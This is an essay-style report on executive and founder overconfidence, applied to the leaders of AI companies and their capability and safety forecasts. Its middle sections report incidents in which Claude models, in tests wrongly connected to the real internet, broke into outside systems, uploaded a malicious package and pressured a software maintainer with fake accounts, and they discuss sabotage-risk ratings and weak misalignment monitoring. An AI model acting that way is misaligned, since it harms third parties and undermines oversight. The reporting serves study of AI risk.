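Overconfidence also has benefits. Hirshleifer, Teoh and Low (2012), in *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?*, used options and press coverage to identify overconfident CEOs between 1993 and 2003. Their companies' share returns were more volatile, as one would expect if they took more risk. They also spent more on research and got more from each dollar of it. Guenzel and Malmendier report that research spending was 27% higher relative to the company's assets, the company obtained 9% to 28% more patents, and each patent received 11% to 40% more citations. Hirshleifer and colleagues found that sales, return on assets and market value relative to assets were no lower than at other companies, so the innovation did not obviously come at shareholders' expense.

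Innovative companies may prefer to hire confident people, which would produce the same figures. Hirshleifer and colleagues tried to rule this out by dropping CEOs who had not been at their companies for long, and the result held. The extra innovation appeared only in industries that were already innovative. *CEO Overconfidence and Innovation* (Galasso and Simcoe, 2010) found a stronger link in competitive industries. AI is innovative and competitive, so these findings are a good reason to expect overconfident leaders to bring AI companies more breakthroughs.

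Hirshleifer and colleagues suggest that overconfidence improves research because managers are otherwise often too cautious for their shareholders' good. A failed project can end a manager's career, while most of the profit from a successful one goes to someone else. Overconfidence harms acquisitions because the CEO takes over a business they know less well and overrates their ability to control it.

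A study of 118 pharmaceutical research projects by Giat and colleagues (2009), which Guenzel and Malmendier summarise, shows how optimism can help. Research managers expected an average output worth $77.5 million a year, and investors expected $12.5 million. The true average was $24.4 million, less than a third of the managers' estimate but about twice the investors'. Investors left to themselves would probably have turned down some projects worth funding.

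This defence of overconfidence works only if decision-makers would otherwise be too cautious. That is plausible when a manager risks their career on a drug that may not work. It is much less plausible when most of the possible loss falls on people outside the company. The decision-maker may then take too much risk even with accurate beliefs, like the founder in the opening section who bore a quarter of the loss, and overconfidence would lead them to take even more.

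*Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) offers the best case for founders in particular. Founders ran 361 of the 2,327 large American companies in the study for at least part of the period from 1992 to 2002. Those companies spent up to 22% more on research and up to 38% more on buildings and equipment than the others. Equal investments in every founder-run company from 1993 to 2002 would have returned 8.3% a year more than similar investments, or 4.4% more after allowing for many other differences between the companies. Founder-run companies also bought businesses closer to their own, and investors did not react badly to these acquisitions. On acquisitions, at least, these founders did not behave like Malmendier and Tate's overconfident CEOs.

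But the founder-run companies' share prices were more volatile, at 50% a year on average against 38% for the rest.

Fahlenbrach's result makes long-held options harder to interpret. A founder who won't cash in seems to think the market undervalues the company, and in the 1990s founders who thought so would have been right on average, so holding options doesn't prove that a particular founder is mistaken. Lee and colleagues, who studied a later period, did not rely on options alone. They also found that founders' forecasts were too high, and they found signs that investors had not noticed this optimism, which would tend to make founder-run companies overpriced.

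The high returns may also partly reflect which founders were in the sample, rather than what they did as chief executives. They had already built large public companies and kept their jobs, and a founder may choose to stay on when the prospects are good. Fitzgerald (2022), in *Til Death Do Us Part*, attributes the disagreement about founders' merits to the difficulty of separating these explanations. Fahlenbrach partly addressed it by following companies in which a founder gave way to someone else. Their market value, relative to their assets, was 12.7% higher while the founder was in charge. Pettersson and Zymeri (2026), in *Founder-CEOs and Firm Value*, studied 1,578 American companies from 2010 to 2024 and also found that investors valued founder-led ones more highly. These are all gains to shareholders, and share prices would not include harm to anyone else unless the company had to pay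 for it.

### Winning the promotion

Boards may choose overconfident people to get these benefits. In a model by Gervais and colleagues (2011), a moderately overconfident CEO is the best choice for shareholders, even when the board can see the overconfidence, because overconfidence leads a cautious manager to take closer to the right amount of risk.

But boards can also end up with overconfident CEOs without wanting them. In a model by Goel and Thakor (2008), managers compete for the top job by running projects, and the board sees how each project turned out but not how risky it was. Overconfident managers underestimate risk, so they take on projects that tend to go either very well or very badly. The board promotes whoever has the best result, which makes overconfident managers more likely to get the job.

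Suppose ten equally able managers run one project each, and the board gives the chief executive's job to the one with the best result. Eight are careful, and their projects earn either $8 million or $12 million with equal chances. Two are overconfident, and their projects earn either nothing or $20 million with equal chances. Every project earns $10 million on average. An overconfident manager will have the best result unless both of their projects earn nothing, which happens a quarter of the time. So one of these two gets the job three times out of four, though they are only a fifth of the candidates. This would be just as likely if their projects either earned $18 million or lost $2 million, an average of only $8 million. An overconfident manager also has the worst result three times out of four, but that doesn't affect the board's choice.

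In this example, the board could recognize a gamble, because only a gamble pays $20 million. In real companies an unusually able manager might also produce an outstanding year, so the board has to guess whether the cause was skill or luck. Guenzel and Malmendier point out that the same thing can happen at every promotion, so overconfidence could become more common towards the top.

Banerjee, Dai and colleagues (2014), in *Executive Confidence and New CEO Selection*, studied 3,188 internal CEO promotions from 1994 to 2011. They measured executives' overconfidence from their stock options before the promotion, so the job could not have caused it. More overconfident candidates were more likely to be chosen. Large, low-risk companies became more valuable after appointing an overconfident CEO, perhaps because they had been too cautious. Riskier and less mature companies did not gain significantly.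 The published version, *Governance, board inattention, and the appointment of overconfident CEOs* (2020), stresses that boards were more likely to make these appointments when their directors were overstretched or hard to remove. It suggests that these boards might mistake luck for skill.

Guenzel and Malmendier cite an estimate that overconfident CEOs are seven times more likely than others to appoint an overconfident chief financial officer, the person best placed to question the CEO's numbers. According to *Who shall succeed?*, boards tend to replace a CEO who retires normally with someone equally confident, but after firing a CEO they usually pick someone more realistic. Ding studied about 3,380 chief executives and found that the overconfident ones were 4.3% more likely to become CEO of another company, and did so sooner, though being forced out largely removed this advantage.

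Altman and Amodei each helped to start the company they run, so promotion contests can't explain how they got the job. But competition between start-ups selects people in a similar way. Many founders place large bets, the ones whose bets pay off end up with the biggest companies, and we rarely hear about the rest. Today's leading AI companies got ahead partly by betting heavily on ever larger models. That may have been good judgement, good luck or some of each, and we can't tell which from their success alone.

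### Why investors back bold founders

Young companies usually get their money from venture capital firms, which buy shares in many start-ups and expect most of them to fail. These firms can lose only what they put into a company, but there is no limit to what they can gain if it succeeds. This gives them reason to like founders who take big risks, whether or not the founders see those risks clearly.

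Suppose an investor can put $5 million into a careful founder's company, which will reliably return $6 million, or into a bold founder's, which has a 10% chance of returning $100 million and otherwise returns nothing. The bold founder's company returns $10 million on average, for a profit of $5 million, compared with $1 million for the careful founder's. It would be a terrible investment for one person's life savings, but an investor who backs 50 such companies has only a 0.5% chance of getting nothing back.

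Now suppose that each bold company also has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of damage to other people, and that the company can't pay for it. The average damage is $10 million per company, twice the investor's average profit. Each investment now makes the world $5 million poorer on average, but the investor's average profit is unchanged.

| Bold companies backed | Chance that none succeeds | Chance of at least one accident |
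|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1% |
| 20 | 12% | 18% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 39% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 63% |

Backing more companies makes the investor safer, because one large success pays for many failures, but it also makes an accident more likely. No success makes up for an accident that kills people or can't be undone. The table also assumes that accidents happen independently. AI developers train their models in similar ways, so one mistake could turn up at several of them at once.

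Most start-ups could never do damage on this scale, so the investor's reasoning is sound for them. It fails for companies that build the most capable models, if the dangers their leaders describe are real.

### When investors replace the founder

Venture investors sometimes replace a bold founder they have backed. Ewens and Marx (2018) examined what happens to start-ups when an outside executive takes over from a founder. Start-ups that had replaced a founder did worse, but this doesn't show that replacement harmed them, because investors are more likely to step in when a company is already in trouble.

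To get around this, Ewens and Marx used the fact that 14 American states changed their laws on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a rival, between 1995 and 2016. When these agreements are easier to enforce, start-ups have fewer outside executives to choose from. The legal changes therefore affected how easily investors could replace a founder but had little to do with any one start-up's prospects. With this method, replacing founders improved performance, the reverse of the earlier result.

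This seems to contradict Fahlenbrach's finding that companies were worth more under their founders, but the two studies covered different people. Ewens and Marx looked at start-ups, where some founders turn out not to suit the job. Fahlenbrach's founders had stayed on after taking their companies public, and by then most of those unsuited to running a bigger company had gone. Even so, 123 of his 372 founder CEOs handed over to a non-founder during the ten years he studied. Neither study measured whether the replacement was more careful about harm to outsiders, and investors who replace a founder to improve returns might well choose someone who takes more risk. Whether anyone can replace the founder of a large AI company is a separate question.

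### Spotting overconfidence in advance

Boards might do better to spot an overconfident candidate before appointing them. Measures based on stock options are of limited use for this because they require a listed share price and years of choices about when to cash in. The refined version of the measure that Ding used counts only people who failed at least twice to cash in options when the share price was 67% above the options' fixed price. Founders also tend to hold shares outright. Fahlenbrach's founder CEOs owned 11% of their companies on average, compared with 2% for other CEOs.

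Forecasting records are more promising. Suppose an unbiased executive's earnings forecasts turn out too high half the time and an overconfident one's 70% of the time. A board could look at two years of quarterly forecasts and reject anyone who was too high in at least six of the eight. On these invented figures, that would catch 55% of the overconfident candidates and wrongly reject 14% of the unbiased ones. With five years of forecasts, rejecting anyone who was too high in at least 13 of the 20 would catch 77% and wrongly reject 13%. The method works but needs several years of forecasts, because two years of results can easily mislead.

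Unlike options, forecasts can also reveal overprecision. About two thirds of companies forecast a range of earnings, not a single figure, so a board can check how often the result fell outside the range. *Optimism or Over-Precision?* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2016) used managers' forecasts to separate optimism from overprecision and found that overprecise CEOs were more likely to expand investment in real assets. A founder could therefore make cautious-sounding forecasts and still be too sure of them.

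A good record of predicting revenue is some evidence of sound judgement, but not much evidence about catastrophes.

An interview may be the most practical check on overconfidence. The consulting firm whose assessments Kaplan and colleagues used charges more than $20,000 for each one and rates candidates on listening and openness to criticism, among other things. Guenzel and Malmendier also recommend that employers test candidates directly for biases, with tests suited to the job. Founders normally aren't assessed this way because nobody interviews them for the position. Several private equity firms, which buy and run whole companies, told Kaplan and colleagues that they never invest without such an assessment of the chief executive, so an AI company's backers could insist on one too. However, a venture investor who wants bold founders might use the results to find them.

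## How AI leaders' forecasts have turned out

The heads of AI companies often publicly predict what their models will soon be able to do, and enough of the predicted dates have passed to check their accuracy. Their forecasts of capability and revenue have been somewhat too optimistic, but more accurate than those of most outsiders. Their companies make far fewer checkable claims about safety, and those have held up less well.

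### What people expected AI to do

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026), a writer who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, reviewed 18 months of forecasts. Todd found that nearly everyone, Todd included, had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it.

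Todd's own formal forecasts come from a panel of 339 experts who answer forecasting questions every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025) set it up because public arguments about AI rarely produce predictions precise enough to be proved wrong. In the table, FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench Pro is a programming test, and the time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

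| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

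The biggest miss was in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the Millennium problems.

Company leaders were almost the only group to expect progress sooner than it came, though Todd thinks they were only slightly off. As a rule of thumb, what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. That error is not trivial, but it is small compared with a median forecast that was 28 years out.

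Expecting powerful models sooner than they arrive doesn't obviously make a founder reckless, because it should lead the founder to prepare for the dangers too early rather than too late. The error could still do harm if the founder cuts corners to beat rivals to a milestone that is further off than anyone thinks.

Some outsiders forecast better than Todd's account would suggest. The website AI Digest asked people to forecast AI's test scores at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their answers with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Todd's panel, answering later, mostly expected a lower score for the end of 2026. AI Digest's respondents were less accurate on two other tests. They expected 62% on Cybench, a hacking test, and 60% on OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, but AI reached 82%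 and 72.6%. Their large errors were again underestimates of progress.

AI leaders have an advantage over all these forecasters, because they see models months before the public does and decide how much to spend on the next ones. The timing of their predictions also favored optimists. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. It did, so anyone who habitually predicted rapid progress would have looked accurate. Musk's optimism proved wrong in 2016, when he said that a Tesla would drive itself across the United States by the end of 2017. Eighteen months of fast progress can't show whether leaders judge each question well or are always optimistic.

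### Predictions with a name and a date

In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of all code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in 12, Fortune (2025) reported. A little over seven months later, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, found that the first prediction had failed even for Anthropic's own code, which was an easier test than all code. AI was perhaps writing most of Anthropic's code, and some teams had reached 90%, but Redwood thought the whole company would take more like nine to 15 months.

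To score Amodei's missed forecast, Redwood had to guess the probability he had in mind. It took "three to six months" to mean a midpoint of four and a half months, which implied about a 65% chance of success within six months and a 35% chance of failure. A rival who had put the chance of failure at 70% would have given twice as much probability to what happened, and so would have beaten him by one bit of information. Redwood estimated that its own forecast had beaten Amodei's by slightly more than that. This is a modest win, because events with a 35% chance happen about one time in three, so a single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence.

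AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is harsher. By September it had settled five of the 11 forecasts it tracks and judged only one correct, a bet by the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. All three settled forecasts by AI company founders had failed: Amodei's about code, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Hassabis's more cautious forecast of human-level AI in five to ten years is still open.

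Todd and the Ledger reach different verdicts partly because they score predictions differently. The Ledger counts a prediction that comes true three months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true, while Todd considers how late it was. The Ledger also picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest. Altman's claim was hard to get wrong because he had written only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025.

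Some bold forecasts came true. In June 2025 Altman wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems able to work out new insights, and by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems. Todd credits Eric Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw this progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt was hired as Google's chief executive and did not found the company, so it was possible to predict this progress without a founder's optimism.

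### Solving alignment in four years

In July 2023, OpenAI made the most ambitious safety promise that came with a deadline. It aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. It formed a team under co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, and promised them 20% of the computing power it had already secured. It acknowledged that success was not guaranteed.

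The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products.

The four years do not end until July 2027, so the aim has not formally failed, but it is very unlikely to succeed. Cotra wrote in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) that nobody has a settled method even for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to escape human control.

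The scientific aim and the promise of resources failed for different reasons. Sutskever and Leike may have underestimated how hard the problem was and so overestimated their chances of solving it. But OpenAI controlled its own computers, so if the team got less computing power than it was promised, the company had chosen to use it for something else, which better forecasting would not have prevented.

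### When the simulation was real

Developers test their models' hacking ability on practice targets. In some tests that an outside partner built for Anthropic, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models then broke into other organisations' systems. In one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did.

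Anthropic had trouble finding the incidents, too. It first searched about 141,000 test transcripts, found three cases and announced them on July 30. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

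Anthropic was wrong to think that the tests were sealed off, and it was briefly wrong about the number of incidents. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, although the evidence was in the company's own records.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in the documents it publishes about new models, but it still ran the models without their usual hacking safeguards, as is normal in such tests, in an environment it wrongly believed to be closed.

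This is not good evidence about founders in particular, because the UK AI Security Institute, a government body with no founder and nothing to sell, also misjudged what Mythos 5 would do in a similar incident. The institute deliberately gave the model internet access for a test, and reported that it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

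### A low rating and its reasons

Anthropic publishes its own estimates of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. In October, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from misalignment, meaning models acting against people's intentions, as very low but not fully negligible. By August 2026 the company's rating was "low". These are official company judgements written by its researchers, not Amodei's personal forecasts. That makes them more important, because they are the closest thing to a safety forecast that a frontier AI developer makes regularly.

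The rating in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on four claims: the models probably have no strong hidden abilities, the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably stop much of what remained. The report lists ways it could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

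In October 2026, METR's assessment appeared in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect an increase in risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than readers would expect.

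How long the rating will hold depends on the reasons for it. If the risk is low because Anthropic has aligned its models and can catch them misbehaving, it may stay low as the models improve. If it is low because the models are not capable enough to do much harm, it will rise with every new model. The company could then be right about today's risk but badly wrong about next year's.

Earlier that year, METR had found a similar problem in an Anthropic report that rated the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR (2026) criticized because it was small and because the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because other evidence that appeared after the model's release showed that the model could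 not do the work.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. As far as METR can tell, Anthropic has been right about the risk each time, but its evidence has repeatedly been too weak to show it, which in an individual would be called overprecision without overestimation.

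METR's agreement is not independent proof either, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company also had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

### Why mistakes about safety last longer

Capability forecasts can be checked and corrected every few months, when a new model is released and tested. Todd's forecasts improved in this way. Todd had underestimated the pace of progress, partly from expecting it to return to its older, slower trend, and partly from not appreciating that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, and later forecasts were more accurate.

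A few years without a catastrophe provide little evidence about whether a founder's estimate of the risk is right. Suppose an AI founder thinks the yearly risk of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 0.1%. Over a decade, the total risk would be about 10% at the higher rate and about 1% at the lower one. After five years without a disaster, the founder should lower the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 49%. Founders and their critics could therefore reasonably keep almost the same beliefs they started with, even if those five years feel reassuring.

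A disaster would settle the argument, but too late to be useful.

Smaller failures can substitute for the missing feedback. Cotra notes that after the recent incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, one stage of training, to improve safety. So leaders do respond to visible failures. Test results are harder to interpret. Cotra points out that a model can score well on an alignment test because training taught it to pass the test, and that companies do not make safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove.

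Nothing in the record shows that leaders who forecast capability well also judge danger well.

### What a proper record would contain

The main objection to this evidence is that a few public remarks cannot show whether someone is well calibrated, that is, whether things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. Leaders rarely attach probabilities to their predictions, and journalists and websites record the startling predictions more than the dull ones. A prediction that sounds overconfident may also be salesmanship aimed at investors, as may the cheerful tweets of founder CEOs.

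The objection is largely right. As with executives' earnings forecasts, a short record can easily mislead. Suppose a founder is 80% confident in each of ten predictions but is right only 60% of the time in the long run. That founder has a 38% chance of getting seven or more right. A longer record would help, but not much if the predictions all depended on the same thing, such as how fast AI improves, because they would tend to succeed or fail together.

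But the objection weakens Todd's favourable verdict on AI founders as much as the case against them, because both rely on public statements. It also doesn't apply to the safety ratings, which are formal documents that a company writes to guide its own decisions.

Leaders would leave a better record if they gave private forecasts to an outsider before making a decision, each with a date, a probability and an agreed way of settling it. Keeping the forecasts private would remove most of the motive to impress investors. Founders, hired executives and safety staff should answer the same questions separately, so that founders can be compared with the rest. Murphy and colleagues' panel shows that hundreds of busy people will answer forecasting questions every month, and putting the panel's questions to leaders would allow a comparison with outsiders.

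Safety questions would have to be about events common enough for the forecasts to be checked. A leader could forecast how many times models will escape their test environments in the next six months, or what share of planted attacks the company's monitoring will catch. In June, Anthropic could have asked its managers how likely it was that any test had an unintended internet connection. Leaders should also write down their reasons, since METR's reviews show that a company can reach the right rating for poor reasons.

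Outsiders would need to see the evidence as well, which is difficult. A separate assessment, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable worry, but readers then have to trust METR's judgement in place of Anthropic's.

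An outsider should also count the incidents, because a company that scores its leaders on how many incidents they predicted gives its staff a reason not to look very hard. Anthropic found the fourth break-in only because it was preparing files for METR.

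## The argument that a great goal justifies a great risk

Even a leader who knows the odds exactly may accept a high risk if the goal seems great enough, so better forecasts would not settle how much risk an AI company should take. Some founders, philosophers and economists have argued that accepting such a risk can be reasonable. Some say that people working to benefit others should be less averse to risk than people working for themselves. Others point to the size of the potential benefit, or say that someone will take the risk anyway, so it is better if that person is careful.

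### Why altruists might welcome risk

In January 2012, Carl Shulman of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on doing good through their careers, imagined in *Salary or startup?* a software engineer choosing between a comfortable job at Google and starting a company. Among start-ups that had raised venture capital, founding teams came away with shares worth $9.2 million on average, but two thirds of the teams got less than $1 million. Each extra dollar benefits a person less than the one before, so a team with an ordinary dislike of risk would value that gamble at only about $900,000.

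The calculation changes if Sam plans to give the money away, because a tenth donation can vaccinate a tenth child, whereas a tenth pair of shoes does Sam little good. Shulman concluded that Sam can often treat giving $1,000 as no better than a 1-in-10 chance of giving $10,000. This is altruistic risk neutrality, the view that someone working for the good of all should maximise the expected good and ignore how widely the outcomes vary.

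Risking a gift for a chance to give more works well for small donors when their risks are independent. If 1,000 people each swap a $1,000 gift for a separate 1-in-10 chance of giving $10,000, charities will almost certainly receive between $700,000 and $1.3 million, close to the $1 million they would have had. But if all 1,000 people rely on the same draw, there is a 90% chance that the charities get nothing. Shulman also noted that the reasoning weakens when one person's gifts are very large relative to the cause, because they use up the best opportunities.

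Paul Christiano, now known for research on AI safety, raised a further problem in *Risk aversion and investment for altruists* (2013). Donors' fortunes rise and fall together, so when markets crash, everyone who supports a cause has less to give, and even a small donor loses money just when the cause is short of it. Christiano still thought altruists should generally choose risky investments, since most causes can absorb more money without wasting it. He thought a founder's own start-up was an especially good gamble, because ordinary founders can't easily share that risk and tend to avoid it.

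This reasoning applies to the ordinary business risk of an AI company. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt in its first year, its investors would have lost money and the world would have lost one developer that cared about safety, but other people could have carried on the work. The reasoning doesn't apply to the risk that a model causes a catastrophe, because that puts the whole cause at stake and nobody would be left to make up for the loss.

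### Double or nothing

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, endorsed risk neutrality about the welfare of the whole world. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and time available. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), an interview recorded in January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether a follower of Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher who wanted to maximise total happiness, should be risk-neutral about social welfare. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried replied.

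Cowen then asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried questioned whether two Earths would be worth twice as much as one, and how anyone could know the odds, but he accepted the hypothetical. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nothing, Bankman-Fried said it might instead end in "an enormously valuable existence".

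| Bets | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every bet wins | Average number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

The chance of surviving ten bets is 0.51 to the tenth power, or about 1 in 840. The average number of Earths still rises by 2% with every bet, because the rare winner has so many. Someone who cares only about that average never has a reason to stop betting, and so will almost certainly lose everything.

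A gambler with the same odds would do better to stake a small part of their money each time. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for making money grow steadily over many bets, they would stake 2% of their remaining money on each bet, and ten losses in a row would leave them with 82% of what they started with. An AI developer can do something similar by releasing a model to a few users first, but this works only if the danger becomes apparent while the model is still contained.

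By 2022 Bankman-Fried had committed more money than any other single source to effective altruist projects and to projects meant to protect the long-term future, according to 80,000 Hours, which had presented him as an example of an ambitious career. FTX filed for bankruptcy that November, and the staff of the Future Fund, which gave away Bankman-Fried's money, resigned, according to the notes to 80,000 Hours' *Sam Bankman-Fried on taking a high-risk approach to crypto and doing good* (2022). Within a week 80,000 Hours had withdrawn its praise. A court later sentenced him to 25 years in prison for defrauding FTX's customers, according to *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (Confino, 2024).

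Judge Kaplan brought up the coin flip at Bankman-Fried's sentencing. He said Bankman-Fried had known that his trading firm was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas, according to a court reporter's post repeated in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024).

One fraud doesn't refute altruistic risk neutrality. Neither Shulman nor Christiano suggested gambling with other people's money, and a risk-neutral person can be honest. But the case shows how the argument fails when its conditions don't hold. It applies to small donors whose losses others would cover. Bankman-Fried was not in that position, and much of what he staked belonged to customers. If all that counts is the average amount of good a dollar does, a founder who believes their own charity does more good than a customer's savings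 has no reason to leave the savings alone, unless they also follow a separate rule against taking them.

Bankman-Fried had some idea of how risk neutrality affects those who practise it, and said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that people trying to help the world would be over-represented among the most successful and perhaps among the least successful too.

### How much risk economic growth could justify

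In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) calculated how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. Suppose AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Judging by what people in the United States will pay to avoid small risks of death, a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average person consumes in a year. A 1% risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10% gain, so another year of AI is worth the risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the loss is 12% and society should not start using AI.

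Jones calls both risk figures completely made up. They show how easily the answer can change, since nobody can tell a 1% yearly risk of extinction from a 2% one.

Even at 1%, society should eventually stop. As people grow richer, they value another year of life more relative to extra consumption, and in this example they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. How soon that happens depends on gamma, the number economists use for how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more. If gamma is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, but if it is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches an upper limit.

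If gamma is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If gamma is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people would be 57% richer and the risk taken would be 4%. If gamma is 3, it should accept a risk of about 2%.

Jones then worked out the largest one-off risk worth taking to introduce AI, compared with a future in which consumption grows by 2% a year and people live 100 years on average.

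| What AI brings | Gamma just above 1 | Gamma of 2 | Gamma of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and lives twice as long | 95% | 30% | 26.9% |

The 7.1% is low, even for infinite wealth, because wealth can raise the value of life only up to a ceiling. With a gamma of 2, life today is worth 6 on Jones's scale and the ceiling is 7, so infinite wealth could add at most one seventh of the maximum. Ordinary growth would make up half of that difference anyway, which leaves one fourteenth, or 7.1%. The gain from longer life has no such ceiling. Dying in an AI catastrophe is as bad for a person as dying of cancer, so a technology that prevents enough ordinary deaths can make up for a large risk of its own.

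Jones finds a gamma (risk aversion) of 1 or less unappealing because it would justify any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, and much of economics uses higher values. With those higher values, a founder can't justify a 10% risk of extinction by promising prosperity alone, but perhaps could by doubling human lifespans. The case for a great risk therefore depends more on how much AI would lengthen lives than on how rich it would make people.

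The model also implies that rich people should be less willing to gamble than poor people, because they have less to gain from further consumption. The leaders of AI companies are among the richest people alive, so a wish for more wealth would be a poor reason for them to accept a risk that most people would refuse.

Jones left out the possibility of making AI safer first. Jones also counted a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population, although many people would consider extinction much worse. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* and found that the case for accepting high risks weakens when the economy would grow without AI.

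Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), starts from the value Americans put on their own lives, which implies that avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income every year to make AI safer is justified in most of the scenarios he tried, even if future generations are given no weight. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports far more government spending on preventing catastrophes. Shulman's two arguments are consistent, because an altruist can take large risks with a career and still want governments to spend heavily on preventing disasters.

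### Whose lives count

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written one paper that seems to favour patience and another that seems to favour speed. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argued that a civilisation spread through space could support a vast number of happy lives, so every year of delay wastes an enormous amount of possible good. Bostrom still concluded that people who want to maximise total happiness should put safety ahead of speed. If civilisation could last a billion years, a year's delay would lose a billionth of its future. An extra 1% chance of extinction would reduce its expected future by a hundredth, as much as a delay of ten million years.

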